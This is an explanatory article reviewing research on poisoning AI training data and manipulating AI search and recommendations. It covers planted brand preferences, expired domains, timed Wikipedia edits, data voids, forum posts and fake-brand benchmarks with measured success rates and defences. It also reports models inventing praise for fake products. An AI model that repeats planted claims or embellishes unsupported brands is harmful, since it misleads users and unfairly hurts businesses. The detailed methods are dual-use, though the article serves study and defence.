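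Some crawlers run the code, so the researchers also loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. About three quarters of the ad slots then filled with a separate embedded page, whose contents the browser keeps apart from the host page's text. Another 5.6% added text to the page itself, but this was Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, none of it written by advertisers. The test left out sponsored articles, which publishers place in the page like any other article. A firm that pays for one may well get its text crawled, but it has to deal with publishers one at a time.

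Text that passes the filters may still reach the model in altered form, because some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues imitated this by asking GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase poisoned pages, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3% of 300 documents, while strings of random characters survived in 1.2%.

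Paraphrasing is meant to change the wording of a text but keep its meaning, so it tends to preserve claims and remove meaningless strings. Rewriting therefore destroys the gibberish attack, which has the best-established threshold, but a rival's false claim about a roofer would have a good chance of surviving.

### What the comments did to the models

Graf and colleagues also trained models on poisoned data to see how much a planted preference would change them. They used three pairs of well-known brands: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers that favored the same brand, put 40 into the training data, and kept 20 for testing. They tested whether a model gave a higher probability to the answer favoring that brand than to the same answer with the names swapped.

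When 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned, the largest model (1.3 billion parameters) chose the planted brand 71.5% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than a clean model. After instruction tuning on unpoisoned data, the difference fell to 2.6 points.

| Model size (parameters) | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
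| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Before instruction tuning, model size made almost no difference to the shift. Afterwards, about 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. These figures are for poison written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, a format that a filter could easily spot. When the researchers removed all the dialogue labels, so the text looked more like an ordinary comment, the largest model shifted by 18.2 points before instruction tuning and by −0.3 afterwards.

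This is a problem for a firm that wants a lasting bias, because its customers talk to models that have gone through instruction tuning. The doses were also far beyond a small budget. By a rough calculation, the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a dose of 0.1% is about a million comments. Even the lowest dose, 0.001%, is about 10,000 surviving comments. At HalfLife's rate, the firm would have to try nearly 8 million pages to get that many, or post about 260,000 comments if it skipped pages without comments. That dose left a shift of 2.3 points after instruction tuning.

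Still, the result doesn't settle whether planted preferences fade. In Zhang, Rando and colleagues' experiments, a planted preference for one printer brand over another survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with less poisoned text per pair of products. The difference can't be explained by later training mainly removing what it targets, because Graf and colleagues' instruction tuning didn't target the planted brands either. The two teams used different training recipes, which may matter. Neither team tested a product or firm that models know almost nothing about.

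### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

Scattering comments across the web is wasteful because the attacker has to guess which pages a developer will use. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two sources that require no guessing.

Many image datasets were only lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wanted to train on them had to download the pictures. Some of the addresses belonged to domains that had expired, so a buyer could take over the domain and serve a different picture. At 2023 prices, control of at least 0.01% of the images in each of ten datasets cost no more than $60 a year. Researchers bought some of the domains and logged the traffic without serving any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

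The $60 bought pictures in datasets for image models, so it is not the price of changing what a chatbot says about a roofer. Common Crawl stores copies of the pages themselves, so buying a domain today doesn't change the text it archived last year.

The other source was Wikipedia's downloadable copies. A false edit made just before the copying stays in that copy permanently, even if volunteers remove it from the site minutes later. The 6.5% estimate for English Wikipedia that Zhang, Rando and colleagues used comes from Carlini and colleagues, who studied 18 months of past edits without making any. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier targets, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Carlini and colleagues add that blocked accounts and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these rates. The bigger obstacle for most small actors is that Wikipedia has no article on their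 topic, such as a local roofer.

The researchers looked for signs that anyone had used the domain trick on two of the datasets and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements on it.

Dataset makers have since partly fixed this weakness. Six of the ten image datasets now come with checksums, which show whether a picture has changed, and the most popular download tool can verify them. Checking is optional, partly because it also rejects pictures with harmless changes. In one dataset, 2.9 million pictures were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million exactly matched their originals.

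Wikipedia's case is less clear. Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day or so while editors catch vandalism. The Wikimedia Foundation went from two copies a month to one in January 2026 and introduced a new export system, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a record from its public task tracker. The foundation gave stability as the reason and mentioned neither proposal. The monthly schedule leaves fewer chances for a timed edit, but a widely used file of current articles still comes from the old system.

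### Which model, and when

Even if a competitor's text reaches the training data, the competitor can't know which model will be trained on it or when that model will be released to the public.

The delay varies widely among recent models. Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro, and Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) dates the launch of Gemini 3 to November 2025, ten months later. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates the end of the company's own crawling to about May 2026, less than four months before the model went on the EU market on September 3. Claude Opus 5 came out on July 23, 2026, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model lists pages that the company's crawler collected as late as that month.

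A new model isn't always trained on newer data, though. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so a page that appeared in February would have missed all three. A cutoff marks only the latest material. OpenAI's crawl for GPT-6 Astra goes back to about March 2013, and the company doesn't disclose how much of the data comes from any given month.

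The EU requires developers to publish such summaries, but they don't help anyone find out whether a particular page reached the training data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by the AI accountability research group AIAL, found that most developers name Common Crawl without specifying which of its crawls they used. No developer listed the websites its own crawler had visited.

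Common Crawl's index is public, so the competitor can check whether it archived a page, but not whether OpenAI or Anthropic kept that page. Asking the chatbot is a poor test, because a false answer about the roofer may come from a page it has just found through web search rather than from its training data. A business can perhaps wait a year or two for an uncertain result, but a volunteer in a council race that ends in ten weeks would need a developer to collect the text, train on it and release the model before the vote.

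## Publishing a page for AI search tools to find

A campaign volunteer who can't wait for a new model can publish a web page in an afternoon. The page can affect an answer only if a search engine has indexed it, one of the AI system's queries returns it, and the system then uses, cites or lists it.

AI search tools cite few of the pages they retrieve. Guerra and colleagues logged ChatGPT's searches on a set of hard research questions and found that it cited 229 pages and retrieved another 9,358 without citing them. That is about one citation for every 40 pages retrieved. A page is much more likely to be cited when the search returns almost nothing else.

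### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018 for searches that turn up few or no results. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, point out that many more people search for "basketball" than for "underwater basket weaving", and people write far more about basketball too. Most voids do no harm until something sends a lot of people to the same search at once. Golebiewski and boyd describe five types:

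- **Breaking news.** People start searching before reporters have published anything reliable. After the mass shooting at Sutherland Springs in November 2017, searches for the town's name brought up false claims that left-wing groups were responsible.
- **Strategic new terms.** Somebody coins a phrase, publishes pages about it and then gets people to look it up. Manipulators did this with "crisis actors" after several mass shootings.
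- **Outdated terms.** Writers stop using a term before the public stops searching for it. Activists and institutions came to publish less about "social justice", and their opponents filled the gap with material about "social justice warriors".
- **Fragmented concepts.** Two phrasings of one subject lead to separate sets of pages. In the summer of 2018, "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned different results with different political slants.
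- **Problematic queries.** Reputable sources often don't address a loaded question in the words people type. "Did the Holocaust happen?" used to bring up pages by Holocaust deniers.

These examples come from ordinary search engines and mostly involve national politics, but an actor with a small budget could use the same gaps. A supplement seller can invent a name for an ingredient, and opponents of a zoning plan can give it a name the council never uses. Guerra and colleagues also cite research that attributes the appearance of Kremlin-linked sites in chatbot answers to data voids.

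### Fifty-six invented topics

Guerra and colleagues tested all five types on AI systems. They invented 56 topics in business, health, law, politics and technology, and published one web page about each. One page explained why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red. Another defined "algorithmic sanctuary zones" as places without sensors or automated decisions. ChatGPT wrote the pages, which were 700–1,000 words long. They contained made-up names and phrases that the researchers could recognize in an answer.

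They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonar Pro, a model from the AI search company Perplexity, about every topic. Each system got a neutral, an excited and a sceptical version of the question, which produced 504 answers. The researchers repeated the questions daily and used the answers from day 25. On each system, more than 80% of the topics had the same outcome that day as in the previous run. The study cost $1,080, or about $19 a topic, but that includes research costs, so it isn't an estimate of what an attacker would pay.

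Almost no information about the topics existed before the researchers published. When they asked ChatGPT about 23 of the topics then, it said that 17 didn't exist and connected the other six to real concepts.

A planted page appeared in 156 of the 504 answers, or 31%. Of these, 144 included both the page's content and a link to it, five used the content without a link, and seven gave only the link. The page on a supposed political meaning of green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi appeared in all nine answers on that topic.

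Adding up the results for each topic gives a success rate of 49% for breaking news, 33% for new terms, 29% for outdated terms, 27% for fragmented concepts and 19% for problematic queries. After adjusting for other factors, such as where the pages were, only two topics differed reliably from the average: breaking news was higher and problematic queries were lower. Guerra and colleagues suggest that search systems favour recent pages and that loaded questions make models more cautious, but they did not test either explanation.

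The breaking-news result is probably the most useful one for a local campaign. The tests used ordinary events, mostly trade fairs and conferences, and added an odd claim that no reporter had any reason to write about. A council meeting might work just as well, though the researchers tested nothing so local.

### An old website, a new one and one that nobody submitted

The biggest differences came from the pages' visibility, meaning how readily search engines find and index a page. Visibility depends on the age, reputation and links of the page's host site. Guerra and colleagues put 20 of the pages on a website that was more than six years old and already had links from other sites. They put 21 on brand-new sites and submitted them to Google by hand. They put the other 15 on brand-new sites too, but left search engines to find them.

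| Where the page was | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established site | 38% | 78% | 52% | 56% |
| New site, submitted to Google | 43% | 14% | 30% | 29% |
| New site, left alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the 15 pages that the researchers left alone appeared in any of 135 answers, most likely because no search engine had found them. Of the other 41 pages, 33 appeared in at least one of the nine answers about their topic. So a single page on a subject with no other coverage usually appeared in at least one answer once search engines had found it.

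The comparison has two weaknesses. Each topic had only one level of visibility, so some of the gap could come from the topics, which varied a lot. The established site also differed from the new ones in age, links and indexing, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

Guerra and colleagues found no significant difference between the three AI systems overall. But their statistical model gives each system a single effect across all the pages, and the table suggests that this hides differences that depend on the type of site. Gemini showed 78% of the pages on the established site and only 14% of those on submitted new sites, while ChatGPT did about equally well with both. Gemini searches with Google, which may favour established sites more than ChatGPT's search does. The percentages are rough because each row covers about 20 topics. Still, a rival with a week-old website would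 apparently have a better chance with ChatGPT than with Gemini, and one with an old website would do better with Gemini.

The wording of the page mattered much less than its location. In a preliminary study, Guerra and colleagues looked at which features were more common in pages that ChatGPT retrieved or cited. Accurate technical terms and statistics were each associated with roughly double the odds of retrieval, while polished prose and keyword stuffing were associated with lower odds. They included the five most promising features in 46 of the planted pages and left them out of the other ten, but this made no detectable difference. The results rule out a doubling of the odds but not a smaller effect, because one group had only ten pages. Perhaps these features help a page beat competing pages, which are absent in a data void.

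### What a careful reader gets

Asking a question sceptically did little to keep the planted pages out of the answer. The pages appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions, 31% to neutral ones and 34% to excited ones, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

Sceptical questions did lead to more caveats. Of the 149 answers that used a planted page's content, 40 (26.8%) included a caveat, such as a remark that no other source confirmed the claim. The rate was 41% for sceptical questions and 16% for neutral ones. Gemini added a caveat in 18% of cases, compared with about a third for the other two systems.

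The 31% figure counts every answer in which the page appeared, including those that cast doubt on it or only listed its link. Of the 504 answers, 109 (22%) used the false content with no warning, which is still a lot for one page per topic. The tests used ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

### The hot-dog champion

Germain's test for the BBC is much better known than any of these experiments, although it involved only one page and one claim. He spent about 20 minutes writing "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", according to The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026). Gemini, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews repeated his claim to be the best, but Anthropic's Claude reportedly did not. Claude may have treated the page as unreliable, or its search may not have found it.

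Germain, in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, calls the trick "so easy a child could do it", which is fair for a subject that nobody else has written about. But he published on his own website, and a BBC journalist's site is probably more visible than a new site made by a child.

Search consultant Lily Ray describes in Search Engine Journal a companion test she ran on her personal blog in January 2026. She published an AI-generated article about a Google "core update", a major change to how the company ranks websites, that had never happened. The article included the claim that Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Google's AI Overviews were presenting the update as real within 24 hours. People write about core updates constantly, but nobody else had written about this one. The fake update resembles the breaking-news topics in Guerra and colleagues' experiment,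 where an invented detail attached to a real subject did well.

The Donut reported on February 24 that the hot-dog trick still worked on AI Overviews, even after the BBC story had come out. The claim also persisted after Notopoulos later tried to take the title.

The opposite happened with bixonimania, an eye condition that the researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented in fake scientific papers. Chatbots presented it as real, even though the papers contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up". She told Scientific American that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser". NDTV reports that chatbots began to change their answers after she went public. By then, researchers in India had cited the fake papers in a journal article. The outcomes may differ because a false medical condition embarrasses an AI company more than a false hot-dog champion does. A false claim about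 a local roofer would probably get less attention than either.

### A made-up concept on ten AI search tools

People without an established website can post on somebody else's. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach. According to Southern's report on the study, *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (2026), four English-language tools cited an invented concept within a week, but attempts with other topics mostly failed. The study also covers six Chinese tools.

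The researchers first asked all ten tools 120 questions to find out which sites they cite. On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of each tool's ten most cited sites. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms, and found low or moderate barriers to both on 15. Reddit was harder because new users must first build a reputation and moderators delete many posts.

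For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues wrote about an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on an existing subject. They posted an article on each topic to nine platforms that AI search tools often cited, then questioned the tools every day for a week. Each article contained planted details, such as a distinctive phrase or number, so the researchers could tell whether an answer had used the article.

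| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Answers citing an article, after a tool's first citation | Answers with a planted detail, after a tool's first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The percentages in the table leave out tools that never cited an article on that topic and the days before a tool first cited one. Across all 1,004 answers from the week, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% contained a planted detail.

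The opinion article and the invented product did worse than the concept. Among the four English-language tools, only Perplexity cited the opinion article, and none cited the product. DeepSeek cited nothing on any topic. The opinion article probably did poorly because it had to compete with existing discussion. The product's result is harder to explain because, as with the concept, nobody had written about it before. One possible reason is that the researchers asked how it compared with alternatives and whether to buy it, and such questions bring in pages about real products. Liu and colleagues say they can't isolate a cause, because the topics and the questions changed together. Other researchers have tested invented products in recommendations more directly.

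The researchers then tried ten more invented topics, including foods, places and shops, with only three posts for each. For nine of the topics, between three and eight tools picked up the posts. No tool picked up the posts on the tenth. Of the 2,100 answers, 32% cited a post. This is close to the 31% in Guerra and colleagues' experiment, but the match may be a coincidence because the two teams used different tools, sites and numbers of pages.

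### More posts, or a better site

Liu and colleagues also compared sites that AI tools often cite with sites they rarely or never cite. They wrote five pairs of matching articles about little-known places and put one of each pair on each kind of site. In all five pairs, the article on the frequently cited site appeared in answers first. On the rarely cited sites, the most successful topic needed 20 posts before any tool picked it up. On the researchers' own WordPress site, 40 posts got no citations in a week.

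That result is worse than the 29% that Guerra and colleagues got with new sites they had submitted to Google. But they waited 25 days, and a longer wait might have helped the WordPress posts too. In both studies, a page on a site that search systems already used did far better than one on an unknown site.

Publishing more articles on a frequently cited site increased citations, but less than proportionally. On Sohu, a Chinese media platform, an invented topic with one article got 24 citations across the ten tools, and another with 20 articles got 128. Each article count was tested with a different topic, so the topics may explain part of the difference. ChatGPT and the Chinese tool Qwen cited none of the Sohu articles, however many were published. A campaign may therefore gain nothing by posting more often on a site that the AI tool it targets doesn't use.

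The delay varied by tool. ByteDance's Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day, while ChatGPT took three to five days. In a separate test, Doubao cited an article within an hour of a GEO firm posting it.

The researchers deleted all the articles after 11 days. Citations then fell, but Doubao still cited the deleted articles about the concept on each of the experiment's four remaining days. A roofer who gets a page of invented complaints removed could therefore keep seeing it in answers for a while.

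### People have to ask the right question

All these tests favoured the attacker in two ways. First, most of the topics had no competing material. Guerra and colleagues did include one heavily covered subject, the Epstein files, to which they attached a nonsensical claim about an acrylic-nails company. The page appeared in one of nine answers, compared with 53% of answers on the other breaking-news topics. A single topic is little evidence, but the weak result for Liu and colleagues' opinion article also suggests that competing material makes the attack less effective. Neither team tested the same subject with and without competing pages, which would be a proper test.

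The tests also relied on people already knowing what to ask. Guerra and colleagues' questions contained the planted term or claim, as in "Is Ulvexa safe for my kids?" The researchers did not test general questions, such as which supplements are safe for children, which would bring up many established pages and probably not the planted one. Somebody who invents a supplement therefore has to get its name to parents first, through a forum or a leaflet, and neither study measured how much that costs or how often it works. Teaching people more of the planted page's wording seems to help, since the success rate rose from 31% to 39% when the researchers added two more of its phrases to each neutral question.

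A rival who wants to discredit an existing roofer doesn't have this problem, because customers already search for the firm by name. But that search usually brings up at least the firm's own website, a directory listing and a few reviews, so the rival's page has to compete with those.

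## Fake products and planted praise in AI recommendations

A homeowner with no firm in mind may ask an AI system for the five best roofers in town. The system then reads pages about several real firms, so a planted page has to compete with all of them. Three research teams have tested whether a small amount of false text can still get an invented brand into the answer. Their success rates range from zero to almost three quarters, and much of the variation comes from how they set up the tests.

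### Changing one name on a real page

In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) built a benchmark called FORGE after Chinese state television showed paid operators getting a fake brand into AI recommendations within hours. They chose 225 products and services in 15 categories, from phones and skin cream to restaurants in Shenzhen. For each one, they ran a real web search in Chinese and saved the first ten usable pages. On some of these pages, they replaced the most prominent real brand with an invented one, such as "Lange" for a phone. They left everything else unchanged, including each page's web address and place in the results. They then gave the ten pages to 12 models and asked each for five recommendations.

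The experiment used saved copies of web pages, so nothing false went online. Luo and Chen counted an answer as a failure if it named the invented brand. This measure is fair because 99% of the 1,154 failures included the brand in the numbered list of recommendations, and the answers they checked by hand contained no genuine warnings about it. When the models read the original pages, none of their 275 answers named an invented brand.

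In the main test, the top three of the ten pages featured the fake brand. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recommended it least often, in 13.3% of cases, and the small open model Ministral-3R most often, in 73.8%. The average was 42.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recommended it in 20.9% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 47.6%. Bigger models were not reliably safer, since Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the fake brand three times as often as Gemini 3 Flash. When models recommended the fake brand, they ranked it first in 57% of those answers.

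The paper's title fits only some of its results. When a single false page was at the top of the list, the two weakest models recommended the fake in 27% of cases, and the other four in 2–11%. The same page had almost no effect in any position from second to tenth, with average rates of 1–4%. Luo and Chen ran this test on only six open models and only for electronics and home appliances, which were among the hardest categories to manipulate. A single page might have a larger effect in other categories, such as restaurants, or a smaller effect on stronger models.

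The top spot in search results may be easier to reach than it sounds. In 52% of the searches for the 225 products, the top result was user-generated content, which is text that any account holder can post. These pages rank well because of the site they are on, but a new post there won't necessarily rank as well as an old one.

More false pages had a much larger effect. On the same electronics products, three false pages out of ten produced rates of 16–64%, and ten out of ten produced 44–100%. Even when every page featured a fake brand, one model named only real brands more than half the time, presumably because it drew on its prior knowledge or on other brands that the pages still mentioned.

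A page with one name changed keeps all the detail of someone's review of a real product, so Luo and Chen also tested two other kinds of false page, each in the top three places. Replacing the whole text with an AI-written review got the fake product into 78% of answers, compared with 38% for changing the name on the same products. Adding a promotional paragraph to an otherwise unchanged page got it into 25%. That lower figure may be due to the real brands left on the page, but the paragraph also mentioned the fake less often.

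The 78% figure is probably the closest to what a rival could achieve with reviews written from scratch, but it overstates the rival's chances because the AI-written reviews inherited the original site's domain and its place in the search results, which a new website would not have.

### Restaurants and phones

Restaurants were the easiest category to manipulate. On average, the 12 models recommended an invented restaurant in 81.7% of cases and an invented phone or computer in 22.8%. Personal services (60.6%), dietary supplements (60.0%) and skincare (56.7%) were near the top, and home appliances (30.0%) were near the bottom.

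Luo and Chen think the difference comes from prior knowledge. To test this, they asked six open models for recommendations without giving them any pages, and compared the brands that each pair of models named:

J = brands that both models named / brands that either model named

J is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The more the models agreed about the real brands in a category, the less often they recommended a fake one (r = −0.65). Squaring that figure suggests agreement accounts for about 42% of the variation between categories, but the estimate is rough because there were only 15 categories.

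Agreement may partly reflect the market itself. Luo and Chen found a somewhat stronger link with the number of different real brands on the retrieved pages, which ranged from 74 for home appliances to 135 for restaurants. If dozens of restaurants appear and none clearly leads, one more unfamiliar name doesn't stand out. Roofing seems closer to restaurants than to phones in this respect. But being local doesn't by itself make a category vulnerable, since the figure for hotels was only 31.7%.

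The pattern also held in English. Luo and Chen repeated the test with ten products in each of three categories, and the averages were 43% for smartphones, 58% for skincare and 87% for San Francisco restaurants.

### Reasoning and invented praise

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Luo and Chen tested two open models with this step on and off, and both recommended the fake more often with it on. The rate for Qwen3.5-9B was 56.9% with reasoning and 38.7% without, and for GLM-4.6V-Flash it was 80.4% with reasoning and 71.6% without.

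They conclude that reasoning makes models more vulnerable, but the size of the effect is doubtful. The same two models also reasoned in the main test, on the same products, and their rates were only 45.8% and 73.3%. Switching reasoning off lowers those rates by just 7 points for one model and 2 for the other. Reasoning clearly didn't protect the models, but it may have made them only slightly more vulnerable.

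When models mentioned the fake brand but left it out of their recommendations, their reasoning typically ran to about 8,000 characters, compared with 1,400 when they recommended it. Careful checking may have helped them reject the brand, or rejecting a brand may just take more words than accepting it.

Models also made up reasons to trust the fake brands. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that technical communities often recommended a fake screen protector called Langyu and that it had survived repeated drop tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro called it the king of value and reputation. None of this was in the altered pages. Across the benchmark, such phrases were 1.5 to 11 times as common in answers that recommended a fake as in answers that didn't. The comparison doesn't show whether models embellish fake brands more than real ones in the same list. Still, a customer who reads such an answer sees what looks like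 the opinion of many users, when the only source is a few altered pages.

### Four defences

Luo and Chen tested four ways to protect the models, all against three false pages.

The first was an instruction to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands that lacked enough support from several independent sources. It made things worse, raising the average rate by 10.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 40% to 84%. The six closed models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, got worse by 24 points on average, while the open models improved by about 3. Luo and Chen suggest that the instruction drew the models' attention to a name they would otherwise have ignored. Another possible reason is that the fake brand met the instruction's standard, since three different pages seemed to support it.

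The second defence allowed a brand into the answer only if the same model would have named it without reading any pages. This removed the fake in 95% of cases, but it also removed 68% of the genuine recommendations. It would be especially likely to exclude an honest roofer who set up last year, because the model wouldn't already know of him.

The third filter required a brand to appear on at least four of the ten pages. It caught 90% of the fakes, but it also discarded 63% of the genuine recommendations. It worked only because each fake was on exactly three pages. When Luo and Chen lowered the requirement to three, the filter caught 2% of the fakes.

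The fourth changed the order of the pages before the model read them, putting news and brand-owned sites first, shops next and user-generated content last. It discarded no pages and helped all six of the open models tested, but it removed only about a sixth of the fake recommendations. The new order stopped 219 fake recommendations but led to 106 new ones, presumably because some of the altered pages were on news or shop sites and moved up.

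*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes a defence that demotes manipulated pages and limits how the model uses any that remain, while trying to keep the honest evidence.

### Pages that appear to agree

FORGE gives a model ten pages and one chance to answer, but a commercial assistant can search again if the first results look doubtful. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, let models do this in a test called SearchGEO. They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer software, and added AI-written pages about an invented brand to real search results. The first search and any closely related searches always returned planted pages, but other searches returned none. Another model judged whether the final answer endorsed the brand.

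Across all types of planted page, the success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with an average of 13.4%. A single page posing as an institution or expert worked in 14.2% of cases. Three pages that independently praised the brand worked in 24.8%, and three that also cited one another worked in 37.2%. Pages that cited one another worked far more often on software questions (66%) than on financial ones (18%).

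Instructions hidden in a page and addressed to the AI system worked only 0.3% of the time. *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* (Virji, 2026) nevertheless warns companies that such instructions already influence which suppliers their assistants pick.

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of pages in tests of Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate was 39% with one source, 55% with two distinct sources that appeared to agree, and 77% with three. Repeating the same source made no clear difference. A rival would therefore gain more from a few pages that look independent than from many copies of one page.

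Position in the results made no significant difference either, which seems to contradict FORGE. However, Chen and colleagues moved three agreeing pages up and down the list, while Luo and Chen moved only one. Pages that support each other may be persuasive anywhere on the list, whereas a lone page may need to come first. The two teams also used different models for this part, so the question is open.

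They also disagree about warnings. Chen and colleagues gave three models longer instructions that ranked types of source by reliability and asked them to check whether a website was genuine. These instructions lowered the success rate for all three models, and Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6%. Luo and Chen's shorter instruction had raised the same model's rate from 13% to 44%. The wording of a warning evidently matters a lot, so a developer would have to test each version on each model.

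### Four models in both tests

The two studies have four models in common. The fairest comparison is between FORGE's main test and the SearchGEO condition with three independent pages, because both put false pages in the top three places.

| Model | FORGE, in Chinese | FORGE, in English | SearchGEO, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 60% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 87% | 52% |
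| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 50% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 47% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Flash looked like the safest model in Chinese, but in English it recommended the fake product in most cases in both studies. The English FORGE figures come from only 30 questions per model, so small differences mean little. Still, the two Gemini models were the most vulnerable of the four in both English tests.

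The results for Claude are harder to reconcile. In SearchGEO, it often noted that the planted pages might be a coordinated campaign and answered from the other pages. SearchGEO's planted pages were entirely AI-written, while FORGE's were real articles with one name changed, which give a model much less to notice. FORGE's results support this explanation, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the fake about half as often when the pages were AI-written (24%) as when only the name had changed (47%). But 24% is still well above zero. The subjects also differed, and a model may be more careful about medicines and investments than about restaurants.

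A model that scores well on one subject also won't necessarily score well on others. GPT-5.4-mini endorsed the invented brand in only 0.8% of SearchGEO's main cases, but it accepted 17 of 18 invented add-ons for AI agents when Chen and colleagues asked about them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none, but in eight of ten questions about OpenClaw, a real agent program, it rejected the program or its add-ons even though nobody had planted anything. Such caution also hurts honest companies that are unfamiliar to the model.

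### Thirteen words on a forum page

Both of these studies begin with the false page already in the search results. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) measured how often such a page would appear there. Deep-research agents are AI systems that run many searches on one question and write a long report with citations. The researchers gave three open agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software, cancelling a cable contract and Mexican restaurants near Austin.

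User-generated pages made up 17–23% of what the systems retrieved, and the same few pages appeared repeatedly. One system retrieved the same YouTube page for all 11 questions it answered about a product comparison. An attacker therefore only needs to guess which pages tend to turn up for the topic, not how a user will word a question.

For each topic, the researchers chose the user-generated page that a system retrieved most often. Whenever the system's own searches returned that page, their software added about 13 words praising an invented product or business to the search engine's short extract from it. They changed nothing on the live web.

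| System | Retrieved the page | Named the invented entity | Named it, when it had retrieved the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

The overall rate is the product of two probabilities. For Co-STORM:

P(named) = P(retrieved) × P(named if retrieved) = 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.31

The abstract says that 38–51% of reports cited the planted text, but the detailed results show that this is how often reports named the entity once the system had retrieved the page. Across all reports, the rate was 22–37%.

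The researchers also added a longer passage to the end of full Reddit threads, where it made up at most 4% of the text the systems retrieved. With three target pages per topic, 18–31% of reports named the invented entity, so the genuine discussion around the passage did little to protect the systems.

Success varied widely by topic. When the systems retrieved the target page, they named an invented roadside assistance service in 45–100% of reports and an invented cryptocurrency investment in 0–30%. They never retrieved the target page for weight-loss supplements.

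After an early version of the paper came out, moderators of a Reddit forum about supplements said people were already trying this on them, and they tightened their rules. The researchers then tested 460 questions based on supplement forums, using a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM retrieved the altered page for 21.5% of the questions and named the compound in 10% of its reports. That is much lower than for restaurants, but somebody could still go looking for a substance because of one forum comment.

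Rates may be lower in commercial products. The three open systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is old by 2026 standards. User-generated pages made up only 3 of the 748 citations (0.4%) from OpenAI's own deep-research system, although the share for Google's was 12.1%. The researchers didn't attack either system because that would have meant publishing false text online.

The researchers also tried blocking eight user-generated sites as a defence. This barely changed an automatic score for report quality, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but they doubt that the score measures what readers lose when first-hand accounts disappear. Software that looks for unnatural text did not help, because the planted sentences were more fluent than what people normally write on forums.

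### What the tests assume

The three designs answer different questions, and only one of them measures retrieval.

| Test | False material | Does it assume retrieval? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | Fake brand on the top three of ten pages | Yes | 13–74% |
| SearchGEO | One to three AI-written pages among real results | Yes, for the first search and related ones | 0–31% |
| Deep research | About 13 words added to one popular page | No, but it assumes that the text stays online and that the search engine picks it up | 22–37% |

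The FORGE and SearchGEO figures are therefore the second factor in the calculation above. If a rival had an even chance of getting three pages to the top of the results, FORGE's average of 43% would fall to about 21%. A new website's chance would probably be much smaller, since Guerra and colleagues' pages on new sites often failed to appear even without competition.

The deep-research study leaves out moderation. A comment that a moderator deletes within an hour may never reach the search engine. But the researchers placed their text at the end of each page, where it was least likely to have an effect, so a comment that survives moderation might have a larger effect than they measured.

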